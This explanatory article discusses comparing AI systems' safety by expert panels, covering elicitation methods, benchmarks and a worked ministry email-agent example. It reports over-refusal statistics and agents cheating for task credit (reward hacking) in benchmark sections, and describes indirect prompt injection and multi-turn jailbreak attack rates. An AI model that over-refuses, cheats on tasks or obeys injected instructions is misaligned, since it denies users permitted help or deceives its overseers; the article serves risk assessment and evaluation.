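# Comparing the safety of AI systems by expert judgement

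## What it means to compare AI systems by expert judgement

Comparing the safety of AI systems by expert judgement means asking a group of knowledgeable people, called a panel, which of several systems is more likely to cause harm and by how much, then combining their answers by a stated method. Buyers, regulators and AI developers do this when test results don't settle the choice. The documented procedure for getting estimates or ratings from the panel is called expert elicitation. Military planners and engineers used it long before chatbots existed, mostly for questions where it would have been unsafe to wait for data, such as how often a nuclear reactor will melt down.

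"Elicitation" has two meanings in AI safety. Expert elicitation means questioning experts to get their judgements, while capability elicitation means getting a model to perform its best in a test, through better prompts, more tools, more attempts or extra training. If testers do capability elicitation badly, the panel receives scores that make the model look weaker than it is, and questioning the experts carefully will not correct this.

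### What the panel compares

Before experts can judge which AI system is safer, they must specify what they mean by the system. It may be the model, which is the trained network alone, or a deployed product, which adds filters on inputs and outputs, account checks, default settings and any tools the developer has connected. It may also be a company's practices, which a review panel grades for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A hospital choosing software needs to know how safe the product is. A regulator worried about a developer publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the network) needs to know about the model, because anyone could then run it without the filters.

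Published figures too often fail to separate a model from the product built around it. In the May 2026 round of *RefusalBench*, a test built from biological research prompts, 19 models received identical prompts and refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's API, the interface other programs use to reach its models. That estimate is rough, with an interval of 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for similarity among answers from the same model. *RefusalBench* attributes the effect to the access path rather than the model's weights, because 99.8% of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety-policy code. A panel that relied on these figures would therefore be rating the products rather than the models.

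A model's name doesn't fully identify the system being compared, because its settings can also affect its safety. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation by more than 40 percentage points.

### Why one score often cannot decide

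The obvious alternative to a panel is a good index. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index, which measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. Four of its five tests are Artificial Analysis' own versions of public tests (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA). The company wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse when a request uses common tricks for getting round refusals. The final score is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful tasks and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

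The weight given to risk relative to over-refusal can decide which of two systems ranks higher. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which FORTRESS-AA takes its name, gave each model a risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100 and both better when low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 14.1 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 got 21.7 and 5.2. Both models are long out of date, but their scores still show the effect of weighting. If each score is subtracted from 100 and the two results are averaged equally, o1 leads by 86.6 to 82.1. If risk counts three times as much as over-refusal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads by 84.0 to 82.4. The order changes when risk carries about 69% of the weight. Artificial Analysis may well use a different formula, but whenever each system leads on one of the two scores, their order under a weighted mean depends on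 the weights. No experiment can find the right weights, so someone has to judge how many refusals of harmless requests are as bad as one answer that helps a poisoner.

The index also leaves out a good deal, as Artificial Analysis acknowledges. The first version covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive), which the company describes as "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use". It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. Malicious tool calls, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are left for later versions. This is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out most of the topics on which people disagree. Artificial Analysis also justifies the index in its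 launch article by citing recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently and did harm in the process, a kind of failure that a refusal test hardly measures.

For its index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This choice is defensible because a motivated attacker would encounter the models in the same way. But it means the index compares products with bare models, so its table doesn't directly show the risk for a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

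A reader has to look elsewhere to learn how agents behave, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The AI security company Gray Swan made its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* public on the same day, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get credit for a task without doing it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Another benchmark measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on 2 December that open-weight models fared worst.

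Different models lead on different benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's models look strong on prompt injection, though, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Rankings can also change within what looks like a single dimension. Help Net Security reported that Cisco's testers ranked the same 15 closed models differently when they used single prompts than when they used longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts safety in this sense as only one part of responsible AI, along with fairness, transparency and privacy, each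 of which has its own measurement problems.

Two tests meant to measure the same failing can also give quite different numbers. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating probability, 11%, on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%. Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, and its figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is lower. GPT-6.2 Astra is newer than the CheatBench results, so the two rankings don't strictly contradict each other. But the two figures for Opus show that a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model.

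Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control. It also does private evaluations for AI labs, and it built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Nvidia's very poor prompt-injection result suggests no favouritism, though that benchmark is not one of the 12. Nvidia also developed a risk taxonomy with Microsoft. Gray Swan is among the taxonomy's supporters, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis has integrated it into its index. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but if the index and the tracker agreed about a model, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

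A test can also become saturated, which means that most systems do so well on it that it no longer separates them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists that benchmark, 400 harmful requests put to 81 models, as saturated. The lab's *XSTest* page does the same for 450 prompts that check whether models can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. However, the HarmBench result comes from putting each request to the model directly, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 methods of attack to the requests. That harder version may still separate the models, in which case a better test would solve the problem without a panel.

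The last difficulty is that a test score doesn't measure harm, which would be true even if every test were fresh and fair. Gray Swan reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, and gives 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. After 50 attempts this gives 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon, and after 300 it gives about 99% for Astra and near certainty for Neon. So the fourfold difference in the single-attempt scores may matter a great deal if the developer closes the attacker's account after the third try, but hardly at all if the developer never notices. Even a successful break only produces text, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on materials, skill, nerve and luck.

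The inference gap is the difference between what a test measures and the real-world harm that experts must infer from it. Experts in a pilot built on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, also had to make this inference. Someone has to make it in every safety comparison, but with a panel it is at least written down.

### Three ways of using experts

Suppose a ministry wants an AI agent to read and sort its staff's email, and has two candidates, A and B. It can ask experts to compare them in three ways, each of which gives a different kind of result.

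The ministry can ask the experts for a quantity, such as the probability that a competent criminal group would succeed if it spent a month trying to make the agent forward a confidential file. Each expert answers for A and for B, usually with a range as well as a best estimate, and the organisers use a stated formula to pool the answers into one probability with its uncertainty. Because the result is a probability, the ministry can also compare it with the figure for a reference system, here the present arrangement with no agent. Suppose the pooled answers are 6% for A, 4% for B and 3% for the present arrangement (invented figures). A's total risk is one and a half times B's, but its marginal risk, the part it adds to the existing risk, is three times as large, at three percentage points against one. A ranking would not show this difference. The weakness of asking for a probability is that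 nobody may ever learn the true value. Organisers partly address this by including seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, to check how well each expert estimates.

A comparison can ask experts to forecast something that people will later observe. For example, it can ask how likely the ministry's security team is to confirm a theft of data through the agent before the end of 2027 if the ministry chooses A, and how likely if it chooses B. Unlike a request for a quantity, a forecast has a date by which the answer will be known. The organisers can then score the forecaster, for instance with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so someone who said 20% gets 0.04 if no theft took place and 0.64 if one did. Over many questions, such scores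 help distinguish accurate forecasters from those who are merely confident. However, the organisers can score only the forecast for the agent the ministry chooses, and the worst harms are too rare to score anybody on. Observed events can also mislead, because if A has ten times as many users as B, it will probably have more incidents even if it is no less safe.

Experts can also rate the systems on several criteria, such as resistance to injected instructions, honesty about unfinished work, quality of the logs and the developer's speed in fixing faults. They then weight the criteria and add up the weighted ratings to rank the systems. Of the three forms of comparison, only this one makes explicit the trade-off between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet above, where the order depended on a weight. It is also the easiest to misread, since a total of 74 against 68 looks like a measurement but doesn't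 give the probability of any outcome. If one system dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, the ranking is the same whatever the weights.

In practice, panels mix these forms. A panel can use an elicited probability as the rating on one criterion, or add some forecasts whose outcomes will soon be known as a check on estimates that can never be compared with an outcome.

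### From RAND to the reactors

The oldest of these procedures comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the Air Force. In 1951 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to take the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts never met as a group. They answered questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers gave them information and reasons drawn from the other answers. The estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs at first and from 167 to 360 at the end. Dalkey and Helmer published the experiment in 1963 and called the method Delphi, the name it still has. The experiment showed that structured feedback can bring experts closer to agreement, but not whether it makes their estimates more accurate, because the right number was never known.

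Nuclear engineers needed accident probabilities but had few accidents to count. The Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led for the United States government and completed in 1975, broke accidents down into chains of component failures and used expert judgement where failure data were lacking. Reviewers in 1978 valued the approach but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The American regulator's next big assessment, which covered five plants and appeared in its final form in 1990, used formal panels of experts, who were trained in probability and gave written reasons for each estimate. Around the same time, the Dutch-based mathematician Roger Cooke developed the use of seed questions to weight experts by how well they estimate. Scoring on several criteria comes from a separate field, decision analysis, where Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the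 theory in 1976.

Panels that assess AI systems use the same tools and face the same problem as the reactor engineers. They also face the added difficulty that a model may be obsolete before the panel reports, whereas a reactor design stays the same for decades.

### When to convene a panel

A workable way to choose between running a test and convening an expert panel is to ask the people who disagree about the systems what result would change their minds. If they name a test that can be finished before the decision is due, the test is the better choice. A panel is the better choice if they would still disagree after seeing the result, because their dispute is about what attackers will do, what a failure would lead to, or how much one failing counts against another. If neither a test nor a panel could change the decision, neither is worth paying for.

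Because the cheating rates from Gray Swan and CheatBench conflict, the ministry should run both agents on a few hundred of its own email tasks and count how often each one cheats. A panel should judge how much harm a successful injection would do, since that depends on who wants the ministry's files and what they would do with them. If the agent will only see internal messages that outsiders cannot tamper with, injection from outside matters far less. The ministry may then find that one candidate is at least as good on every remaining criterion, in which case it doesn't need a panel.

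## Setting the question, the panel and the evidence

If the ministry choosing an email agent asks a panel only whether A or B is safer, each expert would answer a different question. One might think of foreign spies, and another of a clerk who trusts a wrong summary. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because no formula for pooling answers can recover which question each expert had in mind.

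### Absolute, relative and marginal questions

An absolute question is about how large the risk is with one system, a relative question is about how many times larger it is than with another, and a marginal question is about how much the system adds to the existing risk. The ministry's invented figures were a 6% chance of a successful attack with A, 4% with B and 3% with the present arrangement.

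If the ministry has to buy one of the two agents, the relative risk is enough. If it can also choose to buy neither, it needs the marginal risk. To check an agent against a fixed ceiling, it needs an absolute figure. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Ranking two aircraft by safety would not show whether either meets that limit.

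Errors affect these comparisons differently. Suppose the panel overrates criminals and doubles every figure, to 12%, 8% and 6%. A's risk is still one and a half times B's, but a ceiling of 5% now rules out both agents instead of only A. If the panel instead adds two percentage points to every figure, the marginal risks stay the same, but the ratio between A and B falls from 1.5 to 1.33. Organisers rarely know which kind of error their panel makes, so it is safest to ask for absolute figures for A, B and the reference system and calculate the other comparisons from those.

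Absolute figures need not be precise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little past data on AI harms to support exact probabilities. Coarse bands are sensible when nobody knows whether a risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand, but they are less useful for choosing between similar products, since A and B would both fall in a band from 1% to 10%.

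A marginal question also needs a description of the world without the system. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Their baseline was a world where attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test task. This baseline suits the question of what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime, but it would exaggerate what one new model adds if criminals already have another that is nearly as good. For a new release, the better baseline is whatever attackers can already use, and some legal tests use an existing model in this way. Marginal comparison works less well for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, because that harm cannot occur without AI.

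### What a question has to fix

A question about misuse should state who the attacker is, what access they have, which safeguards are running, how long they have, what counts as harm, and whether the system must succeed once or reliably. A question about accidents should describe an ordinary user instead of an attacker.

SaferAI's researchers specified the attacker, the target and the type of attack in every scenario. They graded attackers on a RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Their categories allowed 560 combinations, which they cut to nine by favouring common, realistic attacks and dropping any where they expected AI to make little difference. Leaving those attacks out saves experts' time, but the nine results therefore can't be used to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals in general. Someone comparing two products should choose the scenarios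 before learning which product does badly in them.

The SaferAI study assumes that attackers get full use of the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues note that a further factor could represent the chance of getting that access. That chance may decide a comparison between systems. If attackers get past one product's safeguards 90% of the time and another's 30% of the time, and the underlying models are equally capable, the first product carries three times the risk. Experts told to assume full access would rate the two products as equally risky, because they would be comparing the models without their safeguards.

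The right time span for the questions depends on how long the systems will last. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from September 2025. They wanted a period short enough for experts to use visible trends and long enough for AI to change a great deal. Five years is too long for the ministry, whose agents will probably be unrecognisable by then. Its questions should cover the period until the next planned major update or the end of the contract, whichever comes first.

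Levels of harm are hard to define. Saeri and colleagues used a five-level severity scale and tested it on six experts, who thought aloud as they answered. The pilot showed that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss, because some AI risks already cost more than that each year, so the team raised it to $100 billion. But the level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. The top level also grouped a million deaths with authoritarian lock-in, which the researchers concede might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. A scale that covers 24 risks can hardly avoid such problems, but a comparison of two systems on one kind of harm can avoid them by using a single unit, as SaferAI did with dollars.

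"Can do" is just as ambiguous. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues tell experts that a model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. The cyberattack study describes its capability levels by the hardest task an agent completes in a test that allows one attempt. A model that succeeds one time in three would fail the first standard but might meet the second. As with the safeguard tests, which standard matters depends on whether the attacker can keep retrying unnoticed.

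Organisers sometimes have good reason to leave details of a question open. Saeri and colleagues asked about a future with "pragmatic mitigations" and deliberately kept the description short, because a precise one, such as a share of national income, might have tied experts to a number that meant little to them. As a result, different experts may have imagined different policies. Organisers can reasonably accept that ambiguity for a future that nobody can describe, but they have no reason to accept it for a product whose settings they can look up.

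### Rewriting a vague question

The ministry's first draft of the question is "Is agent A secure?" The word "secure" covers theft, sabotage and breakdown, so the ministry narrows the second draft to one event: "Will anyone use agent A to steal a confidential file?" One expert could still answer 90%, thinking of every spy service over the product's lifetime, while another answers 1%, thinking of a lone amateur this month.

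The third draft is "If a criminal group spends 30 days trying, will it get a confidential file through agent A?" The experts no longer have to guess whether the group will bother to attack, which is a separate question. However, "criminal group" could mean two amateurs or a gang with its own programmers, so the ministry specifies five experienced people with €50,000, who can email staff but have no password and no accomplice inside. It also writes down how the agent will run, since an expert who assumes a human approves every forwarded message will give a much lower estimate than one who doesn't.

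That leaves the outcome. If the agent quotes two sentences of the file in a reply, does the group have the file? What if the security team notices an hour later? The ministry decides that one complete page counts and that later detection changes nothing:

> Five experienced criminals with €50,000 spend 30 days trying to obtain a confidential file through agent A. They can email staff but have no password and no inside help. The agent is the version installed on 1 March. Its outgoing filter is on, and it forwards messages without human approval. What is the probability that at least one complete page of a confidential file reaches them within the 30 days, whether or not anyone notices?

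The question for B has the same wording, except that it gives B's version and settings. In the question for the reference system, the criminals try to trick staff who read their own mail.

Two experts who took no part in the drafting should then explain the question in their own words and decide whether a few borderline cases count. For example, suppose the criminals trick a clerk into sending the file and the agent only delivers their message. If one expert counts this and the other doesn't, the wording needs further revision. The check takes about an hour, and the misreadings in the Cybench pilot suggest that it is worth the time.

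### Multiplying the factors

The rewritten question covers the chance of success in one attempt. How much harm the ministry should expect also depends on how many groups try, how often, and what each success costs. Murray and colleagues write the risk from misuse as a product:

risk = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

In this invented year for the ministry, the 30-day attack counts as one attempt. B is the more popular product, so more criminals have tools ready for it. It can also open shared folders, which makes each theft worse.

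| | Agent A | Agent B | Present arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Attempts per group | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of success | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Average damage per success | €100,000 | €150,000 | €100,000 |
| Expected damage in the year | €120,000 | €240,000 | €60,000 |

B looked safer when the panel considered only the probability of success, but its expected damage is twice A's and its marginal risk is three times A's (€180,000 against €60,000). The gap is much smaller if the minister cares only about whether any theft happens. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in the year is 71% with A and 80% with B.

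The question itself should explain what "average damage" means. If nine thefts cost €10,000 each and a tenth costs €910,000, the average is €100,000, but an expert who pictures a typical theft will answer €10,000. Both SaferAI papers recommend modelling rare, very large losses separately, because people find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

Experts can split the probability of success too. Suppose an injected message makes A obey 30% of the time, A then finds a confidential file 50% of the time, and the file then gets past the outgoing filter 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives 6%. Experts have to estimate each step assuming that the earlier ones worked. A message that succeeds against the agent may also be more likely than average to defeat the filter. If so, the filter's overall failure rate would be too low to use. SaferAI handles this by asking for the probability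 of each step given success in the one before.

Splitting an attack into steps makes each estimate easier and shows where the systems differ, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it has drawbacks. An expert who judges the whole attack can draw on a general sense of how such attacks turn out, including by routes that a list of steps leaves out. Experts may also imagine different methods at different steps, so that the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any attack that someone would carry out. The researchers' rule is to stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step, or when there are good data on the outcome but not on the mechanism behind it.

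Their formula also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although more people would presumably attempt an easier attack. If word spreads that A is the easier target, the number of groups could rise from the ten in the table to fifteen, which would raise A's expected damage to €180,000. Organisers should ask directly how the ease of an attack would affect the number of attackers.

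### From test results to risk

A panel with test results for each system needs a way to apply them to these factors. Righetti (2025) sets out a method in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, written for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance. Righetti considers an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic and breaks the risk into six factors: how many people have the relevant education and money, what share could do the laboratory work, what share could also carry out the plan in the real world, what share would want to, how likely a release is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

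Righetti then describes dangerous capabilities as results that a study could produce. In one example, a trial randomly assigns science graduates to work with or without the AI system, and access raises the share who complete a set laboratory task by ten percentage points. That result goes straight into the laboratory factor for science graduates, but even a perfect trial would leave much of the calculation to opinion. Righetti still had to judge how much such a system would also help trained biologists, and whether better odds of success would lead more people to try.

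The eleven people who reviewed the model estimated each factor, saw the result of multiplying them together, and then gave an overall figure, which could differ from that result and for several reviewers did. When the two differ, it is worth asking the expert why, because the expert evidently believes something that the factors leave out. The reviewers were also less certain about the later factors. Their typical high and low estimates were about ten times apart for the number of actors, a hundred times for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand times for deaths.

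This matters less for a relative question. If two AI systems differ only in how much they help with laboratory work, the later factors are the same for both and cancel out of the ratio. A panel could say which system is riskier, and roughly by how many times, without knowing how deadly an epidemic would be. Deciding whether either system is acceptable still requires estimating those later factors.

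SaferAI asked about capability levels instead of particular systems. A typical question is how likely a crime group is to develop a certain kind of malware if a given test task is the hardest one its AI model can solve. For an attack on small firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels, making 50 estimates per round. Asking about A and B directly would take only 20. The longer exercise lets organisers place a third system on the same scale later without calling the experts back. But two models with equal scores get the same risk estimates, even if one has weaknesses that the test doesn't cover. Models also don't always solve tasks in the same order of difficulty, so a real model's place on the scale is approximate.

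### Choosing the panel

Filling in the ministry's table takes several kinds of knowledge. People who test agents for injection attacks can judge how likely an attack is to succeed. Analysts who follow criminal groups know more about how many groups there are and how often they attack, and only officials who know the files can say how much damage a theft would do. Organisers have dealt with this in different ways. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate severity only for risks they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. SaferAI kept the same experts for every factor, reasoning that estimating one helps with the next. The ministry could also keep the same experts throughout and have the specialists explain their part to everyone first.

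Experts in a subject are not necessarily good at estimating probabilities. Saeri and colleagues required panel members to have two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They acknowledge that the specialists they selected this way had no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. Righetti combined six subject experts with five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. He chose the experts partly for their differing published views, while the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the forecasters without his knowing their views.

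Choosing experts whose errors differ can improve a panel's average more than adding experts. If each expert's error has standard deviation *σ* and any two experts' errors have correlation *ρ*, the error of the average of *n* experts has standard deviation *σ*√((1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.3, this standard deviation is 0.61*σ* for nine experts and 0.55*σ* for 272. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 0.45*σ* for nine experts. These correlations are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones in advance, but people who read the same reports and work in the same few offices probably share mistakes, so a tenth expert from the same team adds very little.

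Conflicts of interest are common because many people who understand AI systems work for the companies that build them. Saeri and colleagues say that some of their panellists may hold posts in organisations with a stake in AI, and that anonymous answers and aggregate reporting limited the effect. Anonymity protects a panellist from an angry employer, but it doesn't remove a shared bias, because the average still includes the answers of people with a stake. The problem is worse when the panel compares two named products. The ministry should ask each candidate about jobs, shares, grants and consulting work connected with either developer or a close rival. Anyone with a direct tie can answer factual questions about the product but shouldn't rate it. Neither developer should pay for the panel, and the report should name whoever does.

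Pay affects who can afford to take part. Righetti gave the subject experts $1,000 and the forecasters $400 and advised them to spend about five hours, which comes to about $200 and $80 an hour. SaferAI's method takes far longer, up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Saeri and colleagues list many of their panellists as co-authors, which is also a reward for academics.

Most people invited to join an expert panel decline. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its study, and nine took part. Those nine may have had more time, more worry about AI, or more faith in putting numbers on risk than the other 34. If the nine gave an average of 10% and the rest would have given 5%, the average of all 43 would be about 6%. A bigger panel doesn't solve this problem. Saeri and colleagues could count invitations in some of their recruitment channels, and 163 of the 826 people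 invited through those channels completed the survey, again about one in five. Other participants nominated themselves.

Experts who volunteer for the panel may be more alarmed than those who decline, or less alarmed, since people who think the danger obvious may see no point in estimating it. For a comparison, the direction of this bias matters less than whether it affects the estimates for both systems equally. If worried volunteers overestimate the risks of A and B by the same proportion, the ratio stays the same. But the ratio is distorted if everyone who has worked with A declines because of a confidentiality agreement, while B's users are free to accept. The organisers should therefore record who refused and why, and ask those who refuse for a single quick estimate for each system. Even ten replies would give some idea of whether the panel is unusual.

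### The evidence pack

Experts also need the same facts. SaferAI gave its panel past attack rates, incident reports and similar historical cases along with the questions. A comparison of products needs an evidence pack like this for each system, with the same headings in the same order and results from the same tests. If system A's pack has twelve test reports and system B's has three, the experts may mark A down for faults that nobody looked for in B. Each pack should describe how testers elicited the model's capabilities for each score, including how many attempts and which tools they gave it.

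Every item should include a date, a product version and the assumptions behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can fail entirely when an unstated assumption is wrong. If the ministry's pack notes that the 40% failure rate assumes the March version of A's filter, the organisers will know which estimates to revisit when the developer changes the filter.

It is harder to decide whether to show experts the organisers' own estimates. Righetti sent reviewers a draft with his figures and reasoning, accepting that it might pull their answers towards his, an effect known as anchoring. Their typical answers were close to his, which could mean agreement or anchoring. Participants in a larger survey, who had not seen his figures, gave roughly similar answers for one of his scenarios, which makes anchoring a less likely explanation. SaferAI tested for anchoring by falsifying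 three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The test is ingenious, but one reviewer catching planted errors doesn't show that plausible figures don't influence people. The ministry loses little by collecting a first set of estimates before it shows anyone its own.

Developers' names can also influence experts. An expert who admires one company may interpret the same test score more favourably when it belongs to that company's system, so the pack should call the systems A and B and leave out logos, slogans and distinctive product terms. This won't always work, because several test results are public and a specialist may recognise a system from a single number. At the end, the organisers can ask each expert to guess which system is which. If most guess correctly, the blinding has failed, and the organisers should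 state this in the report.

A company's name is sometimes relevant evidence, because its record of fixing faults helps predict how safe its product will be next year. In that case, the experts can rate the systems twice, first from technical evidence labelled only by letter, and again after learning the names. The difference between the two ratings shows how much of the result rests on reputation. SaferAI's questions about capability levels avoid this problem because they mention no real product.

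Companies don't disclose everything, so the organisers should send both developers the same written questions with the same deadline. The pack should distinguish between "did not test", "tested but would not share" and "did not reply". The worst approach is to leave a blank and let each expert privately guess the result. Treating a missing result as average is not much better, because it rewards a company for hiding a bad one. But a missing result isn't proof of a bad one either, as a small developer may never have run the test.

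The ministry can then check whether the gap matters. Suppose A's developer won't say how often its outgoing filter fails, and the experts think the true figure is between 20% and 80%. A's probability of success then ranges from 3% to 12%, and its expected damage from €60,000 to €240,000. Even at the top of that range, A is no worse than B, so on these figures the missing failure rate doesn't affect the choice. If it did, the ministry would do better to test the filter than to ask the panel to guess.

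The order of the items can also influence the answers. In SaferAI's study, the experts saw all the test tasks together, and their risk estimates rose with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues suggest that seeing the tasks side by side may have encouraged this pattern, though they did not test the idea. Some of the increase is justified, since a model that solves the hardest task can, by definition, solve the easier ones. But an expert may also raise her estimate a little at each step because she thinks the estimates are supposed to rise, and so give the last task a higher estimate than if she had seen it alone. Giving half the panel the hardest task first would help to reveal this effect.

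With two systems, half the experts should read about A first and half about B. Suppose readers grow more worried as they read, which adds a percentage point to whichever system comes second. If everyone read about A first, B would get the whole point. Mixing the order adds about half a point to each system, so the difference between them stays about the same. On a panel of nine, chance differences between the two halves would hide all but a large order effect. The ministry probably won't be able to tell whether order mattered, but it should mix the order anyway.

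## Running the rounds of estimation

Once the ministry's experts have the question and the evidence pack, the organisers have to collect estimates, show each expert what the others think, and let everyone revise. Three procedures for this are well established, and in all of them the experts start by answering alone. In the Delphi method, they then exchange figures and reasons anonymously in writing. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), they hold a discussion and then answer privately again. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group finishes by making a single judgement together.

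### Delphi by questionnaire

The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is a large Delphi study. It ranks kinds of AI risk, not AI systems, so its results wouldn't help the ministry choose between A and B, but the ministry could still use its procedure.

In September 2025, each expert filled in an online questionnaire. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and once for a future with pragmatic mitigations. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable various actors and industries were and how responsible each actor was for dealing with the risk. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. In November they did the same with October's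 results.

Spreading points over levels would also suit a comparison of products. If an expert thinks agent A will almost certainly cause no trouble but has a 2% chance of leaking the ministry's whole archive, she can put two points on the most severe level. A single rating of "minor" would not show this risk.

Written comments can reveal a misunderstanding, but nobody is present to clear it up. One expert asked whether the panel was supposed to judge total harm (an absolute question) or harm compared with a world without AI (a marginal one). The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. The panel could count all the resulting deaths, or only those that the best alternative test would have prevented. The issue came up after the first round, when changing the wording would have made the rounds hard to compare.

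Few people will read hundreds of comments. In the last round, the feedback on severity showed an AI-written summary above the experts' own words, which readers could open in full. This saves time, but everyone starts from the same condensed version. If the ministry does this, it should at least not use agent A or B to write the summary.

Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, so about one in five dropped out. Dropouts can make a panel appear to converge even when nobody has changed their mind. If five experts answer 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 30%, the average is 9.4%. If the expert who said 30% then leaves and the others repeat their answers, the average falls to 4.25% and the range narrows from 28 percentage points to 4. Organisers should compare rounds using only the people who answered in both.

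### How far the 272 experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues formally tested for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% (according to the article) or 50% (according to its supplement) had to match it exactly. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% passed, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

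Part of this gap probably comes from the test itself. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half the answers must be 5, so the rating meets the second condition or comes close. But the median can be 3 even when few experts answer 3. If 40% of experts answer 2, 20% answer 3 and 40% answer 4, the rating fails because only a fifth of the answers equal the median, even though all of them are within one point of it.

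The consensus figures also describe only the final answers, so they don't show how much the rounds increased agreement. The experts may have agreed from the start that the public was highly vulnerable. The later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers filled in, which saved work but made it easiest to keep the same answers.

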